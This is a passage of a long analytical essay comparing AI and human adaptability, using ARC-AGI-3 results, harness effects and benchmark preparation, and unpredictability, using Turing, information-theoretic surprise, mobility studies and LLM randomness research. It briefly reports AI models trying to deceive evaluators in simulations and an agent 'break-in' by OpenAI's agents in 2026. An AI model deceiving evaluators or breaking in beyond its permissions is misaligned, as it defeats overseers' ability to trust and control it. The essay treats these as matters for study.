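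A person playing under the Standard conditions would lose her train of thought after each move and have only a notepad to rely on. She might still win, but mainly by taking good notes. Astra took good notes, and invented its own shorthand for where things were and which steps came next. Yet its score fell by more than a third when it had to rely on them.

The extra memory gives a model no information about the games, but some other harnesses do. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University that researchers developed using three of the public games. With this harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game but stayed at 0 on yet another. In cases like this, the people who built the harness did much of the adapting, and it helps only where their strategy fits the game. A general-purpose memory is a fairer aid because people also rely on memory when they learn a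 game, as when a chess beginner remembers why she moved her bishop.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher view from independent researchers and benchmark makers, who say Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation and not on true general intelligence. Rival developers can't use OpenAI's harness, but "prompt optimisation" is a poor description of what it does, which is to keep a model's own reasoning and summarise it.

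Memory doesn't explain the whole improvement. Sol also had its reasoning kept in OpenAI's July test, but it scored only 38.3 percent on the easier, public games. Five weeks later, Astra got nearly everything right on the harder ones. Most of that difference has to come from the model. But the harness also matters. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that, with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best score on the Standard harness. A strong model is therefore highly adaptable on these games with a working memory and much less so without one, because whatever it learns about a game is only in the text that the harness preserves.

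Which score matters depends on the purpose. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize told OpenAI that one standard setup keeps comparisons between developers fair. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to win under the Standard conditions. The Provider Adapter score is more natural for comparing AI with people. Even the Standard score is probably higher than the average human tester's, since people averaged an estimated 48 percent on the public games and would presumably do worse on harder ones.

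Other developers caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 100.00 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These figures are not comparable with Astra's 62.7 percent. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, is listed at 97.46 percent but scored 49.8 percent on the Standard harness, which suggests that the list uses the more generous setup and that the gap between the two setups is not limited to OpenAI's models.

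### How much experience, and does it last?

On the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. By the measure closest to Chollet's experience term, it learned these games faster than most people who finished them. Before launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected people to stay more efficient even if machines learned to win.

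But this count leaves out much of what the model had already learned. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and Chollet's formula counts such knowledge as priors. By contrast, StochasticGoose, which won a preview competition in 2025, started with very little. Its small network learned during play which actions would change the picture, and it searched for a winning combination by exploring. It scored 12.58 percent. Astra's efficiency within a game depends on an enormous amount of earlier learning. An adult's does too, though a child reaches that point with much less data.

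The count also leaves out thinking, because it includes only actions that affect the game. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the bill covers the 55 hidden games in that set. Human participants cost ARC Prize roughly $13 per game attempted. This difference matters little for a forecast about 2226, since such prices tend to fall, but an adaptable machine that few people can afford will get little everyday use.

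People also had an advantage that the scores don't reflect. They played about nine games in a sitting and could get used to the format, whereas a model starts each game with no memory of the others. Learning that lasts after a task ends is called continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for it, and none of the ARC benchmarks require it.

The usual substitute is to write things down. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an open-source project in which agents leave manuals for one another. An agent running GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller Google model, scored 37.33 without help and 96.42 with the manuals. So what one system learns can outlast the task and even pass to a different system, much as people learn from books. However, Bedi was writing for a company that sells agent software, and a manual for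 a game is close to a walkthrough. The harder test would be whether an agent that has played a hundred games learns the next, quite different one faster than it learned the first, as people usually do. More notes might make the agent learn faster, or they might just take longer to search.

### Work with no winning screen

ARC Prize concedes that its games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, and does not claim that Astra is AGI. Most work is messier, and it often isn't clear what would count as finishing.

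The broadest evidence on ordinary office tasks comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 language models attempt examples of more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what each occupation involves. People with experience in the job judged that a manager would accept 60 percent of the results without changes, across all models and tasks. For the best models, on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, this share rose from about 60 percent in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. It fell only slightly as tasks got longer, by about 6.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in length.

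These tasks had written answers, and the researchers chose them because a language model could plausibly help. Someone may spend two days on a report without meeting anything unfamiliar, so the results are evidence about broad skill more than adaptability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. An agent that does not notice an early error has failed at the first step of adapting, even if its later work is good.

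Research is a better test because the answer does not exist yet. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Neither model was Astra. Two cases are very few, and researchers may judge rival answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the agents could evidently carry out a project but could not yet produce research that the people who knew the question best would accept.

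### Strange kitchens and mapped streets

Even a new room can be an unfamiliar situation for a robot. *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a test of wheeled, two-armed robots in homes they had never been in. The company trained the model that controls the robots on about 400 hours of household chores from around 100 homes, together with data from other robots and from the web. It then asked the robots to do chores such as moving dishes to the sink or putting clothes in a laundry basket. The robots did better in new homes as the training covered more homes. At around 100 homes, they did about as well as a version that had trained in the test homes.

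That is real progress in handling unfamiliar places, but the chores were familiar. A new instance of a known task is the easiest kind of novelty. The robots also needed exposure to 100 homes, whereas a teenager who has only ever lived in one house can find the sink in another.

Driverless cars have a much longer record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared crash rates over 56.7 million miles driven by the taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Their 2025 study, written largely by Waymo's own staff, found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The taxis are robust, since no two journeys through San Francisco are alike. But they drove in areas that Waymo had mapped in detail, so the study doesn't show how they would cope in a city they hadn't been prepared for. People routinely drive rental cars in cities they have never visited.

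### Fast learners or well-prepared ones?

On the optimistic reading, AI systems are rapidly becoming adaptable. Reasoning models made ARC-AGI-1 solvable, the next generation did the same for ARC-AGI-2, and when the test changed from puzzles to games, scores rose from almost zero to almost perfect in six months. On the other reading, developers train for each new test and then move on to the next. If so, engineers did much of the adapting, as they did with the chess program.

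There is some direct evidence of preparation for the first two benchmarks. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize found that the model's reasoning matched numbers in the puzzles to their correct colours, as in "Target is Green (3)", although the test had given it only numbers. The model must have learned ARC's colour code in training. That does not prove that Google trained it to do well on the test, and *ARC-AGI-3* leaves open whether such exposure was deliberate. The paper explains how deliberate preparation could work. A developer has a model invent new puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains on the successful reasoning and repeats this millions of times. After that, a hidden puzzle is likely to resemble something the model has practised, even if nobody has leaked it.

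ARC Prize's results for smaller models support the same conclusion. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 percent on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but 2.55 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.81 percent. If a high score on the puzzles showed general adaptability, some of that adaptability should have carried over to the games. The gap may arise because the games require exploration and long memory, which the puzzles do not, and a weaker harness could account for some of it. Even so, these results make it hard to treat ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks in general.

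Preparation explains the ARC-AGI-3 results less fully. The hidden games are designed to differ from the public ones, so memorising the public set is of limited use. But a developer could have built thousands of its own games and trained on those. ARC Prize calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard, but outsiders can't inspect how a general model like Astra was trained. Games are also well suited to this kind of training because a program can check whether the player has won.

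This last point suggests a way to tell the two readings apart. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that reasoning models do well where they already have enough knowledge and where something can check their answers exactly. If preparation explains most of the progress, then progress should be fast on games, puzzles and code, and slow where success depends on judgement. The rejected research projects fit that pattern. The results of Mertens and colleagues fit it less well, because no automatic check can determine whether a manager would accept a memo, yet success rose across thousands of such tasks at once. Nobody trained a model separately for each of those tasks, although the models had surely read many memos.

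One case for real adaptability is a demonstration by the business professor Ethan Mollick, which OpenAI cites. He had Sol play Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended, and it beat a randomly generated daily challenge. The training data can't have included a guide to that game, but it could have included plenty about the first Slay the Spire.

The cleanest evidence is a model's score on the day a new kind of test appears, before any developer can react. Models have done poorly on that measure. Two months after ARC-AGI-2 came out, o3 scored 3.0 percent on it, and the best model scored 0.50 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. The harness made the second score lower than it should have been, but even if keeping the model's reasoning had tripled it, as it roughly did for Sol, the result would have been under 2 percent. Nobody has yet tested Astra or its successors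 this way. Doing so would require a benchmark that uses neither ARC's grids nor its games, stays secret until the models are finished, allows a proper memory, and is also given to ordinary adults under the same conditions. If a model scored close to the adults on the first day, it would be very hard to attribute the result to preparation.

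## Unpredictability in people and in AI systems

The argument over whether machines can be unpredictable is older than the field of AI. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

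Turing thought a stronger form of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He answered that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had not worked out what they would do, or had done so carelessly. He thought the objection came from a mistake common among philosophers and mathematicians, the assumption that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns it. Someone can know the rules of chess, for example, without knowing the best opening move.

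Turing expected critics to say that such surprises were his own doing and no credit to the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative act when it comes from a person or a book. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the strongest version of the objection. Someone who sides with Lovelace wants a surprise that careful thought would not have prevented. If Turing guesses a voltage in a hurry and gets it wrong, he would have got it right with more patience.

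Turing replied to what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. According to this argument, no set of rules could tell a person what to do in every situation, such as when a faulty traffic light shows red and green together. Machines run on rules, so the argument concludes that people are not machines. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which people consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which govern their bodies whether or not they know them. People may lack a complete set of rules and still obey such laws. He added that no one could ever search long enough to be sure that the laws don't exist.

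To show how hard the search could be, Turing described a small program he had set up on a computer in Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. The program followed its rules exactly, so Turing, who had the program, could have worked out any reply with enough patience, but it was unpredictable to anyone who saw only its output.

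### Five meanings of one word

The word "unpredictable" can mean at least five things, all of which can occur in a game of poker. The deal is random, so knowing the dealer well doesn't help anyone predict the cards. A player's brain is too complex for anyone to compute her actions in advance, even if it follows the laws of physics exactly. When she bluffs, she hides her plans from people who would profit from knowing them. She may have an original idea, such as a way of betting that nobody at the table has seen before. She may also be unreliable, for example by folding a winning hand because she misread her cards.

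Randomness and complexity are easy to confuse. Most computers produce "random" numbers by running a fixed calculation on a starting number, called the seed. Anyone who has the method and the seed can reproduce the whole series, so chance plays no part once the seed is set. To everyone else, the output of a good generator looks the same as coin tosses. Language models usually use this kind of generator for the random element in their choice of words.

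Matching pennies is the simplest case of strategic concealment. Two players show heads or tails at the same moment. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they don't. A player who picks heads or tails at random with equal probability breaks even on average, whatever her opponent does. To do better, she has to find a pattern in her opponent's choices. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that recognising when someone's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard.

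Original ideas are hard to predict for a different reason. Someone who could predict next year's best new proof in full detail would already have the proof. Unreliability is also a form of unpredictability, but it is simply a fault, as when an accountant makes mistakes that her clients can't anticipate.

### Surprise in bits

If an observer gave probability *p* to an event that then happened, her surprise is −log₂ *p* bits. An event she gave an even chance surprises her by 1 bit, and one she gave a one-in-eight chance surprises her by 3 bits. The unpredictability of a person or machine to that observer is her average surprise over many forecasts.

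A calibrated predictor is one whose stated confidence is right, so that the things it calls 70 percent likely happen 70 percent of the time. Suppose such a predictor forecasts a two-way choice with 70 percent confidence each time. When it is right, the surprise is 0.51 bits, and when it is wrong, 1.74 bits. The average is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or about 0.88 bits. The general formula is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

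A predictor that is right half the time leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the maximum for a two-way choice. One that is right 90 percent of the time leaves 0.47 bits. Raising accuracy from 50 to 70 percent removes only 0.12 bits, while raising it from 70 to 90 percent removes 0.41.

Unpredictability depends on the observer as much as on the behaviour. Matthies, Schlonsak and colleagues (2024), in *FlyAI*, mention a man who installed malware on an American lottery machine, stole the numbers it generated and won millions of dollars. He could predict the draw, although it remained as unpredictable as ever to honest players. Any predictor may also miss patterns that a better one would find, so a figure for human unpredictability is only an upper limit, which falls as predictors improve.

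### Why a coin isn't enough

By this measure, machines passed people long ago. A good random-number generator leaves an outside observer with 1 bit of uncertainty for every two-way choice, which is the maximum, and nearly everyone falls short of it. If that were all the forecast meant, an AI system could fulfil it by producing random output.

The interesting claim about unpredictability concerns behaviour that is hard to foresee but makes sense afterwards. Suppose you ask a friend to recommend a restaurant and she offers to cook for you instead, because she remembers that it's your last night in town. You didn't expect the offer, but once you know the reason, you can see that it's in character. If she had picked a restaurant at random from the phone book, you wouldn't have foreseen her choice either, but there would be no reason behind it to understand. Turing similarly supposed that intelligent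 behaviour departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of computation, but not so far that it becomes random.

Matthies and colleagues tried to make a program less predictable by using a live fly as a source of randomness. They kept the fly in a box, startled it with a fan, filmed it and turned its movements into numbers, which influenced a program that plays Gobang, a game of getting five stones in a row. They report that the fly-driven program beat people, the ordinary program and one that used standard random noise. The study was small, and it is hard to see how a fly could make the program less predictable to an opponent than a good random-number generator would. Any benefit came from varying the moves of a program that could already play, since the fly's movements alone would not win games.

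The same paper defines unpredictability in AI as people's inability to foresee precisely what a system will do to reach its goals, even when they know the goals. A system can therefore be unpredictable even when its results are easy to predict. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be almost certain that she will lose, so the result carries close to zero bits of information. But she can't predict the grandmaster's moves, because if she could, she could play just as well. As a player gets stronger, a weaker observer can predict the player's results more easily but the individual moves less easily.

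In 2016, in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human expert choosing that move at about one in 10,000, a surprise of roughly 13 bits. The move turned out to be a good one, and AlphaGo won the game. One could reasonably cite it in answer to Lovelace's objection, as a surprise that careful thought does not remove.

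AI can be as hard to predict as people without doing what any particular person would do. Turing considered an analogue machine that gives slightly different answers each time it calculates pi. A digital computer could not predict each answer, but it could pick at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, choosing 3.14 with a probability of 55 percent and the others less often. Turing's five probabilities give about 1.8 bits of entropy per answer. If they match how often the analogue machine gives each answer, the digital computer is just as unpredictable, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. A good test would therefore compare the distribution of answers as well as the number of bits.

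### Where people will be in an hour

The best-known attempt to measure human predictability, *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song et al., 2010), used three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 frequent users, and later dropped 5,000 whose records had too many gaps. Each call showed which phone tower was nearest to the user, and a tower covered about three square kilometres on average.

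If a typical person had moved at random among the places she visited, it would have taken about 6 bits to say where she was each hour, as if she were choosing among 64 equally likely places. The real figure was about 0.8 bits, which is like choosing among fewer than two. To turn this into a limit on accuracy, Song et al. used a result from information theory that Robert Fano proved:

*S* = *H*(*Π*) + (1 − *Π*) log₂(*N* − 1)

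Here *S* is the uncertainty in bits, *N* is the number of places and *Π* is the highest share of correct predictions any method could achieve. *H*(*Π*) is the uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and the other term is the uncertainty about where the person is if the prediction is wrong. With 64 places and a *Π* of 0.93, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.42, roughly the 0.8 bits they measured. An ideal predictor could therefore be right up to 93 percent of the time. People who regularly travelled hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

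The 93 percent figure is an upper limit that predictors may not reach in practice. Guessing that a person was wherever they usually were at that hour of the week was right about 70 percent of the time. This method did best at night and worst around lunchtime and in the early evening. The figures also depend on assumptions about missing data, because the typical person's location was unknown for about 70 percent of the hours. But later work suggests that predictors can get close to such limits. *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, by Lu, Wetter and colleagues, studied 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and estimated a limit of 88 percent. Models that used only a person's recent locations reached 87 percent on one class of journeys. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) cites a lower limit of 81 to 85 percent from researchers who took into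 account which places a person could reach next.

A more serious objection is that most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Someone who guesses every second that you haven't moved will almost always be right but will learn nothing about you. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used location data from 604 people in a study of Danish students. At a scale close to that of Song et al., predicting that a person was where they had been an hour earlier was right 88 percent of the time, and the upper limit on accuracy was only 95.5 percent. When they excluded the time people spent in one place and predicted only where each person would go next, the limit fell to 71 percent, and a simple model that chose the most common next stop was right about 40 percent of the time.

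So people are easy to predict while they follow a routine and much harder to predict when they choose what to do next, even if the choice is sensible. If a man leaves the office at four instead of six to see his daughter's play, his early departure can't be predicted from his phone records alone, but his wife could predict it because she knows about the play.

### People who try to be random

People are bad at being unpredictable on purpose. *Voluntary Generation of Hyperchaotic Visuo-Motor Patterns* reports that a 1972 review by Wagenaar concluded that randomness was outside the human repertoire, and it describes later attempts to challenge that conclusion. The best-known fault is switching too often. When asked to imitate a fair coin, people avoid long runs of heads because these don't look random, although real coins produce them. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random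 Sequence Generation* also describes longer-range patterns that a simple tendency to switch cannot explain.

A program can exploit such habits with very little memory. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) describes a physics experiment that relied on volunteers' choices and included a coin-matching game against such a program. The program looked at up to three of the player's most recent choices and predicted the choice that had most often followed them. If she had typed heads, tails, heads more often than heads, tails, tails, it predicted heads after heads and tails.

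Bocharov, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models*, asked volunteers for strings of 1,000 zeros and ones that were as random as possible, and collected more than a hundred other strings from people playing against a predictor for pretend money. They trained programs on a run of one person's choices, typically 100 to 150, to predict the next five. The predictions were right about 64 percent of the time on average. If every prediction was equally likely to be right, each choice still had 0.94 bits of uncertainty, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Playing for gains and losses made no clear difference to how predictable people were. A handful of people produced strings that none of the programs could predict better than chance.

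The figure of 0.94 bits understates how random people are in some games and overstates it in others. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) used more than 60,000 strings of five throws in rock-paper-scissors. A table of what usually follows each sequence of throws had a prediction error of 0.8120, hardly better than the 0.8165 of a naive guess. One probable reason the throws were so hard to predict is that people have different habits, which cancel out when researchers pool thousands of players. An opponent who had studied one player for an hour could do better. But most people can't do this in their heads. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) notes that a player can win consistently only by finding regularities in the opponent's play, and that people do so to a limited extent. A rather poor imitation of randomness is therefore enough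 to stop most opponents from winning consistently.

People produce patterns when they try to be random, even though their ordinary judgements are often noisier than they should be. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, argue that both faults have the same origin. On their account, the mind moves from one possibility to a nearby one and tends to keep going in the same direction. This adds noise to ordinary judgements, because the mind considers only a few possibilities, and adds structure to sequences meant to be random, because each step depends on the last. In two experiments, people made the same errors with distributions they had only just learned, which is hard to explain if the errors come from old habits.

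### A model of human choices

Centaur, the broadest predictor of human choices so far, is a language model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Binz and colleagues made it by further training a model from Meta on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's actions so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next action. It predicted the behaviour of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological theories did in nearly every experiment, and it also predicted well when the story in which an experiment was set was changed.

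Critics replied that Centaur predicts choices without understanding them. When some of them removed the task instructions from its input, it still predicted many choices well, apparently from the pattern of earlier choices alone. This is a serious problem for using Centaur as a theory of the mind. It matters less for unpredictability, which depends only on how good the best forecast is, even if that forecast relies on people repeating themselves.

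The objection limits how far the results extend. A predictor that relies on repetition is least useful when someone faces a choice they haven't made before. The experiments also mostly offered a few fixed options, such as two slot machines, whereas a person who has lost her job has many options that nobody has listed for her. Centaur's results show that people's behavior in laboratories can be predicted more accurately than psychologists' best theories had predicted it, but they are little evidence of how predictable people are when their options are open.

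### Models asked for a random number

Without outside help, many language models are very bad at producing randomness, even though they choose words partly by chance. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked several models for random numbers and found that they often repeated the same ones. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) had models toss an imaginary coin and invent four-digit PINs. Some gave heads and tails almost equally often in one language but nearly always gave the same answer in another. Most models spread their PINs very evenly over the 10,000 possibilities, but the version of Claude in the test kept repeating the same PIN.

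*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test, similar in spirit to Turing's machine that imitates another machine's answers. Each of its 448 problems describes a random process, such as six components that each have a small chance of failing, and asks for one possible outcome. Each model answered each problem 100 separate times, and the spread of its answers was compared with 10,000 samples from the real process. A model failed a problem if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 tries, so a perfect sampler would pass almost every time. No model passed more than 40 percent of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, while Qwen-3.5-2B, a much smaller Chinese model, passed almost 18 percent. Letting models reason first helped somewhat.

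Size and general ability evidently don't fix the problem. Abaskohi and colleagues name the later stages of training as a main cause, and cite work in which models that had not gone through those stages were better at generating random numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), named after numbers that models favour, also attributes the problem to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This is plausible, because training that rewards the best answer will tend to make a model give the same answer every time, even when no answer is best, as with a coin flip.

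The two sides faced different tests, so these results don't show that people are less predictable. The volunteers who typed zeros and ones could remember what they had already typed and correct for it, while a model that answers 100 separate requests has no access to its other answers. The proper comparison would be with 100 people who each name one number. People have favourite numbers too, and seven is the best known.

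The comparison also changes once the model can run code. An agent that calls a random-number generator can produce coin flips as random as any machine's, and Abaskohi and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can convert supplied random numbers into the distribution they need. So although a language model without tools is often easier to predict than a person when asked for random choices, an agent that uses a random-number generator is harder to predict than almost anyone.

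### Hiding a plan

*Failure to Mix* (2025) gave language models a version of matching pennies with unequal stakes. A player trying to match her opponent wins or loses $1.50 when she plays heads and $1.00 when she plays tails. If she plays heads with probability *p*, her average gain is 2.5*p* − 1 dollars against an opponent who plays heads and 1 − 2.5*p* dollars against one who plays tails. These are equal when *p* is 0.4, so no opponent can take advantage of her if she plays heads at random 40 percent of the time.

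The models had difficulty mixing their choices in this way. In a nearly identical game with a different description, they were far less likely to consider the solution from game theory. They instead reasoned about what the other player thought they would think, and their choices became erratic. Abaskohi and colleagues report that other researchers found that models state the right mixture and then don't play it. An opponent who knew a model's habits could exploit this, unless its developers gave it a random-number generator.

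Outside such games, concealment is seldom a matter of choosing randomly between two options. *Voluntary Generation of Hyperchaotic Visuo-Motor Patterns* mentions footballers who feint to send a defender the wrong way. A negotiator may need a convincing story, more than random choices, to hide how badly she needs a deal. Some AI models have tried to deceive their evaluators in simulations, as mentioned earlier, but nobody has a fair way to compare them with people, because researchers can count only the deceptions they detect, which leaves out the most successful ones.

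### Fifty metaphors about time

If unpredictability means originality, the most relevant tests are requests with many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real conversations with a chatbot and gave each one 50 times to each of more than 70 models. A separate program converted every answer into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were. A similarity of 1 means that two answers are practically the same. For 25 leading models, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

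Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The models' usual metaphor for time was a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar whatever they contain, because they share a subject and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed really different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still exceeded a similarity of 0.8. That accounts for a good part of the effect but not all of it, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, and changing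 the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

They acknowledge that models often compare time to a river, as 80.5 percent of the 750 metaphors they collected from 15 models did. Among the 617 answers that settled on a single metaphor, the variety was equal to that of 1.86 equally common metaphors, which is log₂ 1.86, or about 0.9 bits. An observer who knows these models' habits is therefore less uncertain about which image they will choose than about the toss of a coin, although the language contains hundreds of possible images.

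Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. Many English speakers would probably also say "river" or "thief" if asked for a metaphor. My guess, which would be easy to test, is that 50 people would still produce more than 0.9 bits of variety, because they have led different lives, whereas 50 copies of one model have the same training.

A population of people may well be less predictable than a set of models, even if a single person is no less predictable than a single model. For example, someone who tells the same three stories at every dinner is quite predictable to her husband. For a forecast about individuals, the fair comparison is between one model and one person who answers the same question repeatedly without remembering her earlier answers, but nobody can run this experiment on a healthy adult.

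Ideas that surprise experts are at the other end of the scale. AlphaGo's move came from a system that could play only one game, but by 2026 general AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Experts who had failed to solve those problems could hardly have predicted the solutions, but they could check them afterwards. Machines already produce ideas that are hard to foresee but sensible in hindsight, mostly where a proof or a final score can show that the idea was good. For everyday requests, the available evidence suggests, but does not prove, that AI is more predictable than people.

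### Running the machine twice

Even when a language model's behaviour is too complex to work out by analysis, an engineer who can first run a copy with the same inputs and the same random seed can, in theory, predict its output exactly. No one can run a copy of a person, and no improvement in AI will remove this difference.

In practice, running a copy of an AI system to predict its behaviour helps less than it seems to. Running the copy takes about as much work as running the original, so people still have to run the system to find out what it will do, only earlier. An agent that reads web pages, answers emails and deals with other agents also gets inputs that nobody can give the copy in advance. Turing anticipated part of this problem when he wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some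 extent.

A user has no copy of the model to run, so she has to learn how it behaves from experience, as she would with a colleague. This is difficult because small differences in a request can matter a great deal. In the coin-tossing study, changing the language of the request could turn a nearly fair coin into one that always landed the same way up. In the matching-pennies study, a new description of almost the same game changed how the models approached it. People also answer differently when a question is reworded, which psychologists have studied for decades, but it would be very strange for a colleague to toss fair coins in English and only heads in another language. For an ordinary user, models may already be harder to predict in this respect than people are. Testing this would require giving people and models the same pairs of rewordings, which the studies described here did not do.

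### Knowing when a model will fail

The best case that AI is already less predictable than people rests on its unreliability. We can usually assume that a human professional who does the hard parts of a job well will not fail at the easy parts. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that this assumption does not hold for language models. The models tested made more mistakes on questions that people find hard, as expected, but there was no level of difficulty at which a user could simply trust the answers. Newer models make fewer errors, though rare errors can be the hardest to predict.

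Researchers have tried to predict whether a model will succeed at individual tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each task on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge it requires, and measures how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. For models such as GPT-4o, the method correctly predicted success or failure on new tasks about 88 percent of the time. If every prediction is made with the same confidence, about 0.53 bits of uncertainty remain per task. The 88 percent figure may be less impressive than it sounds, because if a model succeeds at 80 percent of a set of tasks, a forecaster who always says "success" will be right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about the individual tasks.

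The method also assumes that someone can rate a task's demands beforehand. This is easiest for tasks like those already in the tests, and hardest for the novel situations that matter most in this forecast. No one could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 from the games and the model alone, because the result depended so much on the harness.

Predicting what future models will be able to do is even harder. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists unpredictability among the things that make every AI risk worse, because new capabilities often appear sooner than experts expect and safety measures lag behind. These surprises, however, are failures to forecast progress in a whole field. Someone who is badly wrong about next year's models may still predict this year's quite well.

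Several times in 2026, AI agents acted in ways that their developers had not foreseen, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents mentioned at the start. People surprise their employers too, but employers know roughly which problems to guard against, such as theft, resignation and drink. The equivalent list for agents is incomplete. No study has measured this unpredictability in bits for people and agents doing the same job, so any ranking rests on judgement, but agents currently seem less predictable than competent employees in how they go wrong. Developers have stronger commercial reasons to remove this kind of unpredictability than any other kind.

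## Whether a machine could match people at all

The usual argument that some machine could match people, given unlimited time, has three premises:

1. A physical system produces human adaptability.
2. A machine can do what that system does, exactly or closely enough.
3. Neither adaptability nor unpredictability depends on being alive.

If all three premises are true, a machine could in principle handle new situations as well as people do and be as hard to predict. The third premise would be unnecessary if engineers could copy a person exactly, because the copy would include whatever life contributes. But an approximate copy leaves something out, and the third premise is that it could lack metabolism, growth and the risk of death and still match people.

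The argument describes only one way a machine could match people. Chess programs beat people without playing the way people do, and a machine might be adaptable in its own way. Refuting a premise therefore removes a reason to think that a machine could match people, but doesn't prove that none could. Most of the objections concern adaptability, since a machine with a random-number generator is already unpredictable in the crudest sense.

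### Gödel's theorem

There is good evidence for the first premise. People with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain often do badly on the card-sorting test described earlier because they keep using the old rule after it has changed. Alcohol or a night without sleep can make a healthy person less flexible too. The evidence gives no sign of a soul, though someone who believes in souls can answer that a soul needs a working brain as a pianist needs a piano.

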